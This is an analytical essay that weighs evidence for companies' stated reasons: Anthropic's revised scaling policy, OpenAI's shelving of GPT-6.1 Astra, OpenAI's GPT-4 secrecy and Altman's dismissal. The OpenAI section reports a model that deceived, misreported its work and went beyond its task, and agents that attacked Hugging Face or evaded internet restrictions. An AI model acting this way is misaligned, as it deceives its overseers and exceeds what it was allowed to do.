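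It was natural to suspect a connection. Duffy and Eadicicco, writing for CNN, said it was unclear whether there was one. They dated the ultimatum to the Tuesday of the announcement in one paragraph and to the day before in another. Klepper and colleagues put the meeting on the Tuesday.

The meeting can't have produced the policy, because Anthropic released a rewritten framework, a roadmap and a risk report the same day, and Kaplan had spoken to TIME before its story appeared. But the quarrel with the Pentagon began before the meeting. Hegseth had dismissed AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars" in a January speech. It is therefore worth testing whether Anthropic would have kept its pause commitment without pressure from the Pentagon.

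Every number in the following calculation is illustrative. An observer might start with a 10% probability that Pentagon pressure led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment, because the dispute with the Pentagon concerned a different policy. In AFP's *US Defense Dept gives Anthropic Friday deadline to drop AI curbs* (2026), the company describes the talks as being about its "usage policy", which governs what customers may do with Claude. The pause commitment was part of the scaling policy, which governs when Anthropic may train and release its models. Dropping it would not have given the Pentagon the disputed surveillance or autonomous weapons uses.

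The timing strongly supports the explanation that pressure from the Pentagon caused the change. If it did, there might be a 50% chance that Anthropic would announce the change in the week the dispute came to a head. If the two were unrelated, the announcement could have come in any of about 20 weeks, so the chance is 5%. The first chance is 10 times the second, so prior odds of 1 to 9 that pressure caused the change become 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%.

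Karnofsky's account counts against it. He wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, since February 2025, which was months before the Pentagon announced its contract with Anthropic. If the Pentagon's pressure was not needed, an account like this might be 90% likely. If the pressure was needed, it might be 15% likely, since he could have argued for the change all year without success until the dispute tipped the balance. That is 6 to 1 against, and the odds fall to 10 to 54:

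1/9 × 10 × 1/6 = 10/54, or about 16%

Together, the two pieces of evidence raise the probability from 10% to about 16%. The coincidence makes the suspicion reasonable, but evidence that the change was already under way cancels most of the coincidence's effect on the probability.

That result depends heavily on trusting Karnofsky's dates. Suppose there is some chance that he would have told the same story whatever had happened, in order to protect the company. His statement is then more likely under both explanations, and the difference between them shrinks:

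| Chance that he would have said it regardless | Ratio against the Pentagon explanation | Probability that the Pentagon's pressure was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 16% |
| 20% | 2.9 | 28% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 40% |
| 100% | 1 | 53% |

Even a 20% doubt about his honesty halves the weight of his evidence. Anyone who completely distrusts the company has only the coincidence as evidence.

There are good reasons not to distrust Karnofsky that much. Thomas wrote that discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to Anthropic's staff as early as January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had been visible inside the company for at least three months. Many colleagues could have contradicted both men. It would still be wrong to count Thomas's statement as separate evidence with its own ratio of 6 to 1, which would lower the probability to 3%, because he and Karnofsky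 are describing the same history. His statement mainly confirms Karnofsky's dates, which moves a doubtful reader up towards the top row of the table.

OPB reported that two days after the meeting, Amodei declared that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's final demand. This is separate evidence against the pressure explanation, because a company that had weakened its main safety policy under Pentagon pressure would probably also have given some ground on what the Pentagon had actually requested. If refusal was 60% likely for a company that had changed the policy for other reasons and 30% likely for one that had yielded to pressure, the probability that pressure explains the change falls from 16% to about 8%. The ratio shouldn't be much larger than two to one, because a company might concede something minor to soften its refusal of a bigger demand.

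The ratio of 10 to 1 for the coincidence may also be too high. Observers noticed the ultimatum because it happened that week. If Anthropic had published a month earlier or later, they might have pointed to a funding round, a rival's launch or a new bill, so the chance that some suspicious event would occur around the same time was much greater than 5%. If the coincidence counts 3 to 1 in favor and Karnofsky's account counts 6 to 1 against, the probability is about 5%, even before counting the refusal.

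### Why that week, and why that year

The coincidence is evidence about why Anthropic announced the new policy when it did, which may differ from why it changed the policy. Anthropic could have decided on the change for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon, then chosen to publish it when a larger story would draw attention away or when looking flexible might help in the talks.

Karnofsky's dates don't count against the idea that the dispute affected the timing, since a company can choose when to release a text it has been drafting for a year. An observer who starts at 10% and counts only the coincidence would therefore think this 53% likely. Two other facts lower that figure. A company hoping that nobody would notice would not have offered interviews to TIME, and thezvi reports having confirmation that the board had approved the changes only "very recently", which is an ordinary reason to publish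 then. If these facts together count 3 to 1 against, the probability falls to 27%, still well above the 8% for the claim that the Pentagon's pressure caused the change.

Karnofsky's reasons don't explain why the board approved the policy so late. They had existed for a year, so they can't be what changed just before Anthropic adopted it. His account is good evidence of what motivated him and of where the proposal came from, but the leadership and the board also had to agree.

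Drafting, which Karnofsky described as long and laborious, may explain part of the delay. He also said the leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. As that date approached, the old commitment became likely to cost money. A board could have acted then because it feared distorted risk assessments, because it feared a pause that would help nobody, or because a pause would be very expensive.

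### Commercial pressure

Commercial pressure is harder to assess than the ultimatum, because it predicts almost the same events as the stated rationale. A company that stops training new models loses both its customers and its influence over the technology. Kaplan's remarks about competitors fit either concern. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he said that a company that stopped would "most likely lose relevance as an innovator", which could worry both a safety researcher and an investor.

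Press headlines that attribute the change to competition shouldn't count as separate evidence, because they are mostly interpretations of the same few texts. Duffy and Eadicicco reported that Anthropic had blamed the old policy for hindering its ability to compete in a growing market. The announcement contains no such statement. Anthropic complains there that governments had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety.

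The content of the revision gives weak evidence in both directions. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already paid for and dropped the promises that would have cost most in future. A company protecting its revenue would do that, but so would one that thought the future safeguards were unachievable, so the likelihood ratio is perhaps 1.2 in favour of the commercial explanation. The new Risk Reports count against that explanation, because they cover some models that the company uses only internally and invite criticism that a purely commercial firm would rather avoid. But Williams and Freund note that the information is broadly similar to what Californian law and the European Code already expect, so publishing it may add little burden, and a ratio of 1.3 against seems about right. An observer who began with 50% confidence in the commercial explanation would finish at 48%.

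Lobbying should be more informative. If Anthropic dropped the commitment because pausing works only when everyone does it, it should campaign for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund think its efforts fell short of what that reasoning called for. But Duffy and Eadicicco mention a recent $20 million donation to a political group that supports AI safeguards, and Amodei publicly called for the whole industry to slow down that September. Critics can reply that seven months is a long time to wait, and that an industry-wide slowdown might benefit a leading company anyway.

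Karnofsky's account shows that commercial cost was a consideration for him as the person who led the drafting. He wrote that he wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", and that declaring a high threshold crossed could have been extremely damaging to the company. He also said that he didn't value business goals for their own sake, and that burdensome rules with small benefits provoke a backlash against safety work. But he was describing his own motives, and no comparable account exists for the other people who had to approve the policy.

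A commitment in the new policy could eventually provide a test of the two explanations. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. A company with a clear lead could slow down without letting a less careful company overtake it, but it would still lose sales. The commercial explanation would therefore become much less likely if Anthropic gained a clear lead and kept its promise, and more likely if it gained one but argued that the lead wasn't clear enough.

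### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. The model had failed the company's tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

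Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved in another way, by becoming less "lazy", or less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between the two. A model trained to keep going until it finishes may also keep going when it should stop and ask for permission.

Many outlets carried the story, but nearly all of their information came from OpenAI. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Rai, Mint and Gangwar, 2026) relied on the Wall Street Journal's report, and *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited the New York Times. The coverage therefore amounts to roughly one piece of evidence, OpenAI's statement that the model failed its tests. No one outside the company had published results for the model.

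The decision may be more informative than the explanation if it cost OpenAI enough to count as a *costly signal*, an act whose cost makes it unlikely unless the claimed reason is sincere. Suppose that shelving a model loses a company an amount C in sales. The company also gains an amount R in reputation and relief from political pressure. A company that sincerely fears the model gains a further amount D, the value it places on avoiding the danger. A sincere company shelves the model if R + D is greater than C. An insincere one shelves it only if R alone is greater than C. The act therefore separates the two only when:

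R < C < R + D

If C is 10, D is 8 and R is 3, only the sincere company shelves the model. If outside pressure raises R to 12, the insincere company shelves it too, so shelving the model is no longer evidence of sincerity. An observer therefore needs to know how much OpenAI gave up and how much it would have suffered for going ahead.

### What OpenAI gave up

The cancellation came at a bad time for OpenAI's business, the day before its annual developer conference opened. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day of the cancellation. According to Gangwar, people had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, which many business customers pay for.

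But OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, launched the week before. It lost only the extra revenue that GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned. OpenAI also planned to train the underlying model further for later versions of GPT-6, so it had only delayed most of the return on its investment. Headlines variously described the release as cancelled, shelved or paused, which made the sacrifice sound larger or smaller than it was.

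As a made-up example, if the new model would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 5%, and a replacement arrived three months late, the delay would cost about 1.25% of a year's revenue. That is a lot of money, but a large company could survive losing it. The loss would be greater if customers moved to Anthropic in the meantime and stayed there.

Going ahead could also have badly damaged OpenAI. That summer, hundreds of its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The company had just disclosed that on 20 September another agent had got round its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that this was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, but few people would have cared about the distinction if OpenAI had then released a model it knew exceeded its instructions. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for later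 that week, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Sam Altman had also joined calls for slower development, so an October launch would have been awkward for him.

With R this high, what OpenAI gave up by shelving the model is weak evidence of sincerity. A company that cared only about lawsuits and senators might have made the same choice. The decision would have been stronger evidence a year earlier, when OpenAI would have had less to fear from a launch.

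### Failed tests or outside pressure

If OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October had the model passed its tests, then the failed tests were a necessary reason for not releasing it then, as the company implied. Otherwise, outside pressure or some other problem would have stopped the release even if the model had passed.

OpenAI released three models in September, even though it was already under pressure from the public Hugging Face attack and the Florida lawsuit from June. One of them was GPT-6 Astra, which the company had rated "critical" for its ability to attack computer systems. Suppose these launches were 60% likely if OpenAI's decisions depended on test results, and 20% likely if the pressure was enough to block a release by itself. The launches would then favour the official explanation by 3 to 1.

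The details Jain gave also count slightly in its favour. A company that wanted a flattering excuse could have said it needed more time for testing. Admitting that the model deceived its users gave the Florida attorney general something to use against OpenAI, and OpenAI's researchers could have contradicted the claim if it was false. A cautious likelihood ratio for these details is 1.5. Combined with the earlier evidence, this takes an observer from even odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

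The ratio for the other launches may be too high, because the pressure grew during the month. OpenAI did not report the 20 September incident until the 25th, so it may have approved Sol and Luna before its executives knew how the public would react. If the ratio is 1.5 instead of 3, the result is 69%.

In response to the incident, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, which suggests another explanation. A company whose model fails a test in September might normally retrain it and launch a few weeks late, but with training paused, OpenAI may not have had that option. The failed tests would still have been a necessary cause, since a model that passed would not have needed retraining, but the pause could explain why the company abandoned the release instead of postponing it.

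Even if the tests very probably mattered, the pressure may have mattered too. Jain said that the model missed "the bar", and OpenAI sets that bar. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint, yet OpenAI kept selling it. Perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse, or perhaps companies find it easier to hold back a new model than to withdraw one that customers already use. OpenAI may also have become stricter about unauthorised behaviour after a summer of incidents, in which case it might have released the same model with the same test results in 2025. The failed tests and the outside pressure would then both have been necessary for the decision to hold the model back.

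### Documents that would change the odds

Anthropic's decision produced far more text than OpenAI's, including a long official explanation, a personal account, and arguments between employees and critics. This material makes one rival explanation, the ultimatum, unlikely. It does little to show whether commercial pressure played a part, because the change spared Anthropic a possible future expense, which the company would have welcomed whatever its reasons. OpenAI's explanation comes from a few remarks by one executive. But OpenAI's decision went against its immediate commercial interest, and its other launches that month provide a comparison, so an observer can be moderately confident that the test results influenced the decision.

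For Anthropic, a dated draft from 2025 that already lacked the pause commitment would be more reliable than anyone's memory. If the draft counted 30 to 1 against the Pentagon explanation, replacing the 6 to 1 assigned to Karnofsky's account, the probability of that explanation would fall from 16% to about 4%. An email from early 2026 proposing to placate the Pentagon by dropping the commitment would instead strongly support the Pentagon explanation. Neither document would resolve the question about commercial pressure. For that, an observer would need the papers the board saw before it voted, especially any forecast of what a pause would cost and any record of whether directors asked about it.

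For OpenAI, the most useful document would be one showing the pass mark for the alignment tests and when the company set it. If OpenAI set the mark before the summer's incidents and GPT-6.1 Astra then missed it, that would suggest the pressure was not necessary for the decision to hold the model back, while evidence that OpenAI raised the mark in September would suggest that it was. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same tests would also help. If OpenAI released that model even though it had fallen below the mark, the failed tests could not be the whole reason for holding back its successor.

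## What OpenAI's internal records showed about its stated reasons

Outsiders have internal records that bear on two of OpenAI's earlier decisions, but none like them for its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its non-profit mission. The dispute made private emails among the founders public, and former directors and executives testified under oath at the trial in spring 2026. The emails help explain why OpenAI stopped publishing the details of its models, and the testimony helps explain why its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

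### Competition, safety and GPT-4

When OpenAI launched, its founders said it would "freely collaborate" with other researchers. But in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, design, hardware and training method, as well as how it had assembled the training data. It cited competition and safety as reasons, without saying which mattered more or whether either alone would have been enough. It also promised to show further details to some outsiders, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

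Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, ranked the two reasons in an interview published the day after the release. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became capable of more harm. His ranking is more informative than the technical report's mention of both reasons together, because a company that presents itself as working for humanity gains little by admitting that competition came first. If competition was also a sufficient reason by itself, OpenAI would have kept the details secret even if it had thought GPT-4 harmless. Safety would then have been an operative reason for Sutskever but not a necessary one for the policy.

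Vincent also asked about the risk of lawsuits over copyrighted training data, which OpenAI had not given as a reason for its secrecy. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. Competition explains both omissions, but fear of lawsuits cannot explain why OpenAI hid the model's size, because nobody can sue over a parameter count. Fear of lawsuits could still have been an extra reason for hiding the data. Sutskever did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out having used pirated material, but most lawyers would advise an executive not to answer that question, whatever the truth.

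### An email from the company's first month

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded his co-founders a message from someone who thought that giving AI away might make it more dangerous. Sutskever replied within the hour, and Musk answered his reply with "Yup". Sutskever wrote that if AI suddenly became very powerful, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe version, so it would make sense to become less open as that point approached. He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment.

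The email confirms that OpenAI did not invent the safety reason for the GPT-4 report, since Sutskever, one of the company's founders, had held a version of it seven years earlier. In 2016 he feared that someone careless or malicious would exploit a sudden leap in capability, while in 2023 he feared that ordinary, gradually improving models would make it easy to cause great harm. Both are safety concerns, but a company could stop believing in one and still believe in the other.

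The other stated reason, competition, appears in a later email. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote to Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, publishing its research would help Google "for free". Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, and called Karpathy "exactly right". At least two of OpenAI's leaders had therefore received the argument five years before GPT-4, though this does not show that they agreed with it. In the charter it published that April, OpenAI said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing. It did not give competition as a reason for publishing less until later.

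The emails add one reason, recruitment, which explains OpenAI's earlier openness rather than its later secrecy. Someone who knew that OpenAI shared its research partly to attract staff would have expected the sharing to end once the company could attract them by other means, while someone who thought it shared on principle would have expected it to continue. Messages from before the launch support Sutskever's remark. Brockman wanted the announcement to appeal to researchers, or at least to those the founders hoped to hire, and Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". But both men were discussing how to word an announcement, which is not quite the same as setting a policy on what to publish.

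Sutskever's later account is hard to reconcile with his 2016 email, in which he described openness as temporary but correct for the time being. When Vincent asked him in 2023 why OpenAI had changed its approach, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." Taken alone, his answer suggests that the founders had believed in open-sourcing and then changed their minds. He may have meant that their public position had been wrong, or he may have come to remember a plan as a mistake. The email is better evidence of what he thought in 2016 because he wrote it then.

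Even a private email may be written to influence its reader. Musk had promised to cover whatever other donors did not give towards a $1 billion commitment, and he had just passed on a warning about openness, so Sutskever had a reason to reassure him that the openness would not last. The remark about recruitment did nothing to reassure him, so it is probably the most candid part of the message.

OpenAI itself released the email in a post answering Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI (2024) quoted it to show that Musk had known the company would not always share its science. The quotation in the body of the post stops just before the remark about recruitment. The remark does appear in the full email, which OpenAI published with the post and CCStartup quoted, but like Anthropic's redlines, it was easy to miss. The cut has an innocent explanation, since the remark had no bearing on whether Musk had agreed.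 But the main text gave readers a principled reason for closing and left out the practical reason for having been open.

### What one founder's email cannot show

Musk replied "Yup" five minutes after an email that made several claims. He may have been agreeing with the point about safety, the meaning of "Open", the recruitment tactic, or all three. Altman and Brockman also received the email, but the released thread contains no reply from either.

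Brockman's other messages suggest that his reasons only partly overlapped with Sutskever's. In March 2016, he wrote in a draft answer for *Wired* that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. This is the same safety argument Sutskever made, but it doesn't mention recruitment. Two years later, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground, and that to keep it the company should, among other things, be seen to provide a public good to researchers. Reputation was therefore another reason for openness, at least for Brockman.

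The founders could not reliably read one another's motives. In September 2017, during negotiations over turning OpenAI into a business, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. They said his stated reasons had changed and asked whether building advanced AI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return drive their own decisions. If colleagues who negotiated with Altman for weeks could not tell what he wanted, an outsider cannot learn it from an email Sutskever wrote.

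The founders also wrote these emails roughly five or more years before the GPT-4 report. Sutskever, Altman and Brockman still held senior posts at OpenAI in 2023, but by then the company had a popular product and a large investment from Microsoft, so their reasons may have changed. The emails show that OpenAI's leaders were aware of both stated reasons long before the decision. Only Sutskever's interview indicates how much each reason mattered at the time of the decision.

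### Accounts of why the board dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid" with it, and said this had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities (OpenAI, 2023). The board gave no examples. Staff and investors objected, and Altman was back within days.

The new board then commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI (2023), a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the lawyers and oversaw their work. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, but not the report itself.

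The remaining evidence is testimony from the 2026 trial. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever had voted for the dismissal as directors. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom the board made interim chief executive, had no vote.

| Who spoke | When | Under what duty | With what interest | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board | November 2023 | To the non-profit's mission; no oath | Defending a sudden decision | Altman was not consistently candid with the board |
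| OpenAI's committee, summarising its lawyers | March 2024 | To the company's mission; no oath | Stability under a reinstated chief executive | A loss of trust, unrelated to product safety |
| Toner | Trial, 2026 | Oath | Lost her seat when Altman returned | A pattern involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight |
| McCauley | Trial, 2026 | Oath | Lost her seat when Altman returned | Repeated dishonesty, which others copied |
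| Sutskever | Trial, 2026 | Oath | Had to defend both his vote and his change of mind | Lying, and setting executives against one another |
| Murati | Trial, 2026 | Oath | Runs a competing AI company | None of her own for dismissal; she wanted Altman to stay |

The accounts agree that honesty was a reason for Altman's removal, although the people giving them had opposed interests. The committee that supported his return had no wish to flatter the directors who had removed him, yet it reported WilmerHale's conclusion that their public statement "accurately recounted" their decision and rationales. The strongest support is a memo written before the decision. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed writing it to the board in 2023, and that it accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The internal record therefore matches the official reason, unlike in the census case, where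 internal emails contradicted it.

The memo also shows that the public statement was incomplete. Sutskever complained that Altman pitted executives against one another and that this was damaging trust and productivity at the company. The public statement mentioned only Altman's communications with the board. WilmerHale also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease "internal management challenges". These problems may have influenced some votes as much as anything Altman told the directors.

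The board's statement also said that it had followed a "deliberative review process", but WilmerHale later found that it had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. The two descriptions do not quite contradict each other. Gold and Delouya report in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that Sutskever testified to spending months collecting evidence, so the directors could have deliberated for a long time and still have heard only one side.

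WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", though it accepted that the decision was within the board's discretion. This is a judgement about whether the removal was justified. It doesn't show that the directors' stated reasons were not their real ones, because a board can sincerely act on a reason that does not compel it to act.

### Four votes and no single cause

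Before the dismissal, the board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. If removing Altman required a majority of all six, the four votes had to come from the four other directors. Any one of them could therefore have blocked the decision, like a member of a committee that requires unanimity. Whatever persuaded the least certain director was thus necessary for the decision, even if the other three hardly considered it.

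Sutskever's change of mind shows how fragile such a majority is. According to Fortune, he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. He could still have believed that Altman had been dishonest but given more weight to the effects of the dismissal.

Adam D'Angelo, who stayed on the board after Altman returned, cast the fourth vote. The other three directors can describe what he said in meetings, but they cannot establish why he voted as he did.

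Toner's testimony suggests that the directors did not rely on one event. She testified that they spoke of "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause". Fortune adds that a starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns to her. If this is right, each director would have voted the same way if any one incident had not happened. But different directors may have had different incidents in mind. That would explain why the public statement was vague, since "not consistently candid" may have been the most specific description that all four accepted.

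The directors may have had other reasons to be vague. They may have feared a defamation suit, wanted to protect the people who had complained, or wanted to present a united front, as committees of experts often do. Inside the company, Murati also pressed the board for a fuller justification because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

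### Safety or honesty

The question of whether the board dismissed Altman over safety or over honesty may have no single answer, because one incident described at the trial involved both. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. According to Courthouse News, McCauley testified that Altman once told the directors that three variants of ChatGPT had been through this review, when only one had.

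*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a similar account from Murati, who testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that he had not been telling the truth.

If these accounts are accurate, Altman made false statements, and they were about safety reviews. Three invented directors could all vote to dismiss a chief executive over such a statement for different reasons:

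- The first would also have dismissed him for a false report about the company's debts. Her reason is honesty.
- The second would have dismissed him for skipping the review even if he had told the board openly. Her reason is safety.
- The third would have tolerated either fault alone. She would have argued with an honest executive about the missing review and reprimanded a dishonest one over the debts. But she thinks that a board responsible for safety cannot do its job if it gets false reports about safety.

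The third director's decision required both the honesty concern and the safety concern, so neither alone can be the "real" reason. All three directors could sign a statement that the chief executive had not been candid.

OpenAI's actual directors seem closest to the third. They wrote that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board's work, which they defined as advancing OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified about growing doubts that the non-profit board had meaningful oversight of the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". On this account, honesty mattered so much because the board needed it to oversee safety.

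Other incidents are similarly ambiguous. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that Altman did not tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, which a director could regard as a failure of candour, a failure of caution or both. McCauley also discussed a claim that Altman had misled another director about whether she wanted Toner off the board. Toner had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's safety policy. Directors who thought Altman was manoeuvring against one of them might also have acted partly to protect their seats.

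WilmerHale's finding appears to contradict the safety explanation. According to OpenAI's summary, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust" (OODAloop, 2024). The lawyers may have meant that no director thought a particular product was dangerous. That would be consistent with the testimony, because someone can object to a false report about a safety review without believing the model is unsafe. If they meant that safety played no part, their finding conflicts with what McCauley later said about oversight. Only the full report could show which they meant.

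A director's opinion of the safety board also affects how to classify the incident. Lopatto (2026) reported that Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and that she thought there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety. Skipping a cruder review removes less protection, which makes a complaint about the incident more likely to be about the false report. Mint quotes Murati as calling her criticism of Altman mostly "management related", although one of the things she described was a model's exemption from safety review.

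The witnesses corroborate one another less than a reader might expect from their number. Sutskever and Murati had complained about Altman to the board, and Sutskever's approach to Toner helped start the process. The directors then discussed the evidence with one another. Their agreement is strong evidence of what they came to believe as a group, but it does not count as four separate observations of Altman's conduct. The two accounts of the safety board also concern different statements to different people, so neither confirms the details of the other.

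### What Altman and OpenAI replied

Altman rejected the accusations. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so." Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that when Molo said business associates had called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that. He also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Gold and Delouya write that he responded to most of the accusations by asking to see the specific testimony or saying he was unaware of them, and that he called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

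These replies concern whether Altman was honest, but they don't address the directors' motives, because people can act on false beliefs. If Altman could prove that all three variants had been through the safety board, the dismissal would look less justified, but McCauley could still have voted for it because she believed otherwise.

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit structure, had sued only after failing to gain control of it, and was trying to harm a competitor. Musk owns a rival AI company, so a bad motive is plausible, but it would not make any email he uncovered less genuine.

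### A verdict about dates

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had said during the trial that the case depended on whom the jurors believed. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors instead found that Musk had sued too late, after deliberating for less than two hours in May 2026. The judge then dismissed the case.

The verdict therefore did not establish whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether Altman had lied to his board, or why the directors dismissed him. Even a verdict on the substance would probably not have explained the dismissal. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a profit-seeking structure, and the dismissal came up mainly as evidence of Altman's credibility. An observer who reads that OpenAI "won" has no reason to revise their view of why the directors dismissed him.

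### What a lawsuit leaves out

Each side in a lawsuit looks for evidence that helps it. OpenAI released emails that made Musk appear to have agreed with its plans. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Altman's former colleagues to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes. An outsider who sees only the evidence each side selected can easily overestimate what it proves.

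Suppose a founder wrote 200 emails about company policy. If money motivated him, each email has a 10% chance of containing a sentence about money. If it didn't, the chance is 1%, since people mention money for many reasons. Finding such a sentence in an email drawn at random therefore favors the money motive by a likelihood ratio of 10. But an opponent who searches all 200 emails would find at least one such sentence 87% of the time even if money did not motivate the founder, and almost always if it did, so the likelihood ratio of that discovery is only about 1.15. An observer would learn more from knowing how many of the emails contain such a sentence.

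Musk and OpenAI could each produce context that the other left out, which partly corrects for selective disclosure, but only for facts that at least one of them wanted known. Musk's company also trains AI models, so neither side had an obvious reason to look for emails about the legal risks of training data. Whether those risks were a reason for OpenAI's secrecy remains about as uncertain as it was after Sutskever's interview.

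Lawyers also choose the questions, and Musk's needed only to show that former colleagues thought Altman dishonest. Learning which reasons were necessary to each director's vote would have taken different questions, such as how McCauley would have voted if the misreported review had concerned something unimportant, or if Altman had openly admitted skipping it. The lawyers had little reason to ask such questions in a trial about Altman's credibility.

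An oath deters lies about facts more than lies about reasons. Prosecutors could in principle check how many variants had passed the safety board and charge a witness who lied about it, but it would be far harder to prove that a director had lied about which of two sincere concerns moved her. An oath also does little to prevent honest mistakes. The witnesses testified two and a half years after the dismissal, when they had already seen the board's explanation and many others. Toner's recollection of "a phrase we used" is good evidence of how the directors had described their reason to one another, but weaker evidence of what had first persuaded her. Sutskever's memo does not have this problem, though he wrote it to persuade the board and may have left out grievances that would not have helped.

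Internal records leave out some reasons. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he preferred not to put his thoughts on fundraising and hardware in an email, and suggested talking in person. Many of the released emails also contain blacked-out passages. The message that attracted the most attention at the trial was one Murati sent Altman during his brief absence, telling him that things were "very bad", but it does not explain why the directors had removed him.

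Such material also comes from leaks. Tech Brew reported in April 2026 that *The New Yorker* had based an investigation on Sutskever's memos and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Whoever leaks documents also chooses which ones to hand over, as lawyers do in a lawsuit. Amodei had left OpenAI years before the board dismissed Altman in 2023, so his notes can show what he thought of Altman but not why four directors voted for the dismissal.

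Internal records of this kind exist mostly for decisions that somebody fought over, and this is the hardest bias to correct. Suppose companies make 100 decisions and publish a misleading reason for 10 of them. If half of the misleading cases end in court but only 5% of the honest ones do, the court records will contain five misleading reasons and about four or five honest ones. Someone who studied only those records would conclude that companies mislead the public more than half the time, when the true figure is 10%. OpenAI's two decisions are a sample with the same bias. They came to light because two founders fell out and one of them could afford a long lawsuit, which most dissatisfied committee members cannot.

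## How far the reasons of a standards committee can be recovered

Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI emails public, but people rarely sue a standards committee to learn its reasons. Committee members comment and vote in writing, which leaves other records. The committee's rules require only some members to give reasons, so the records cover those members' views much better than the rest.

### Agreement on a text

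ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share their procedures. Under their joint directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), a standard begins as a proposal, which needs the support of two thirds of the participating countries that vote. Experts then write a working draft. After that, the national standards bodies receive a committee draft and normally have eight weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment and may go through several drafts.

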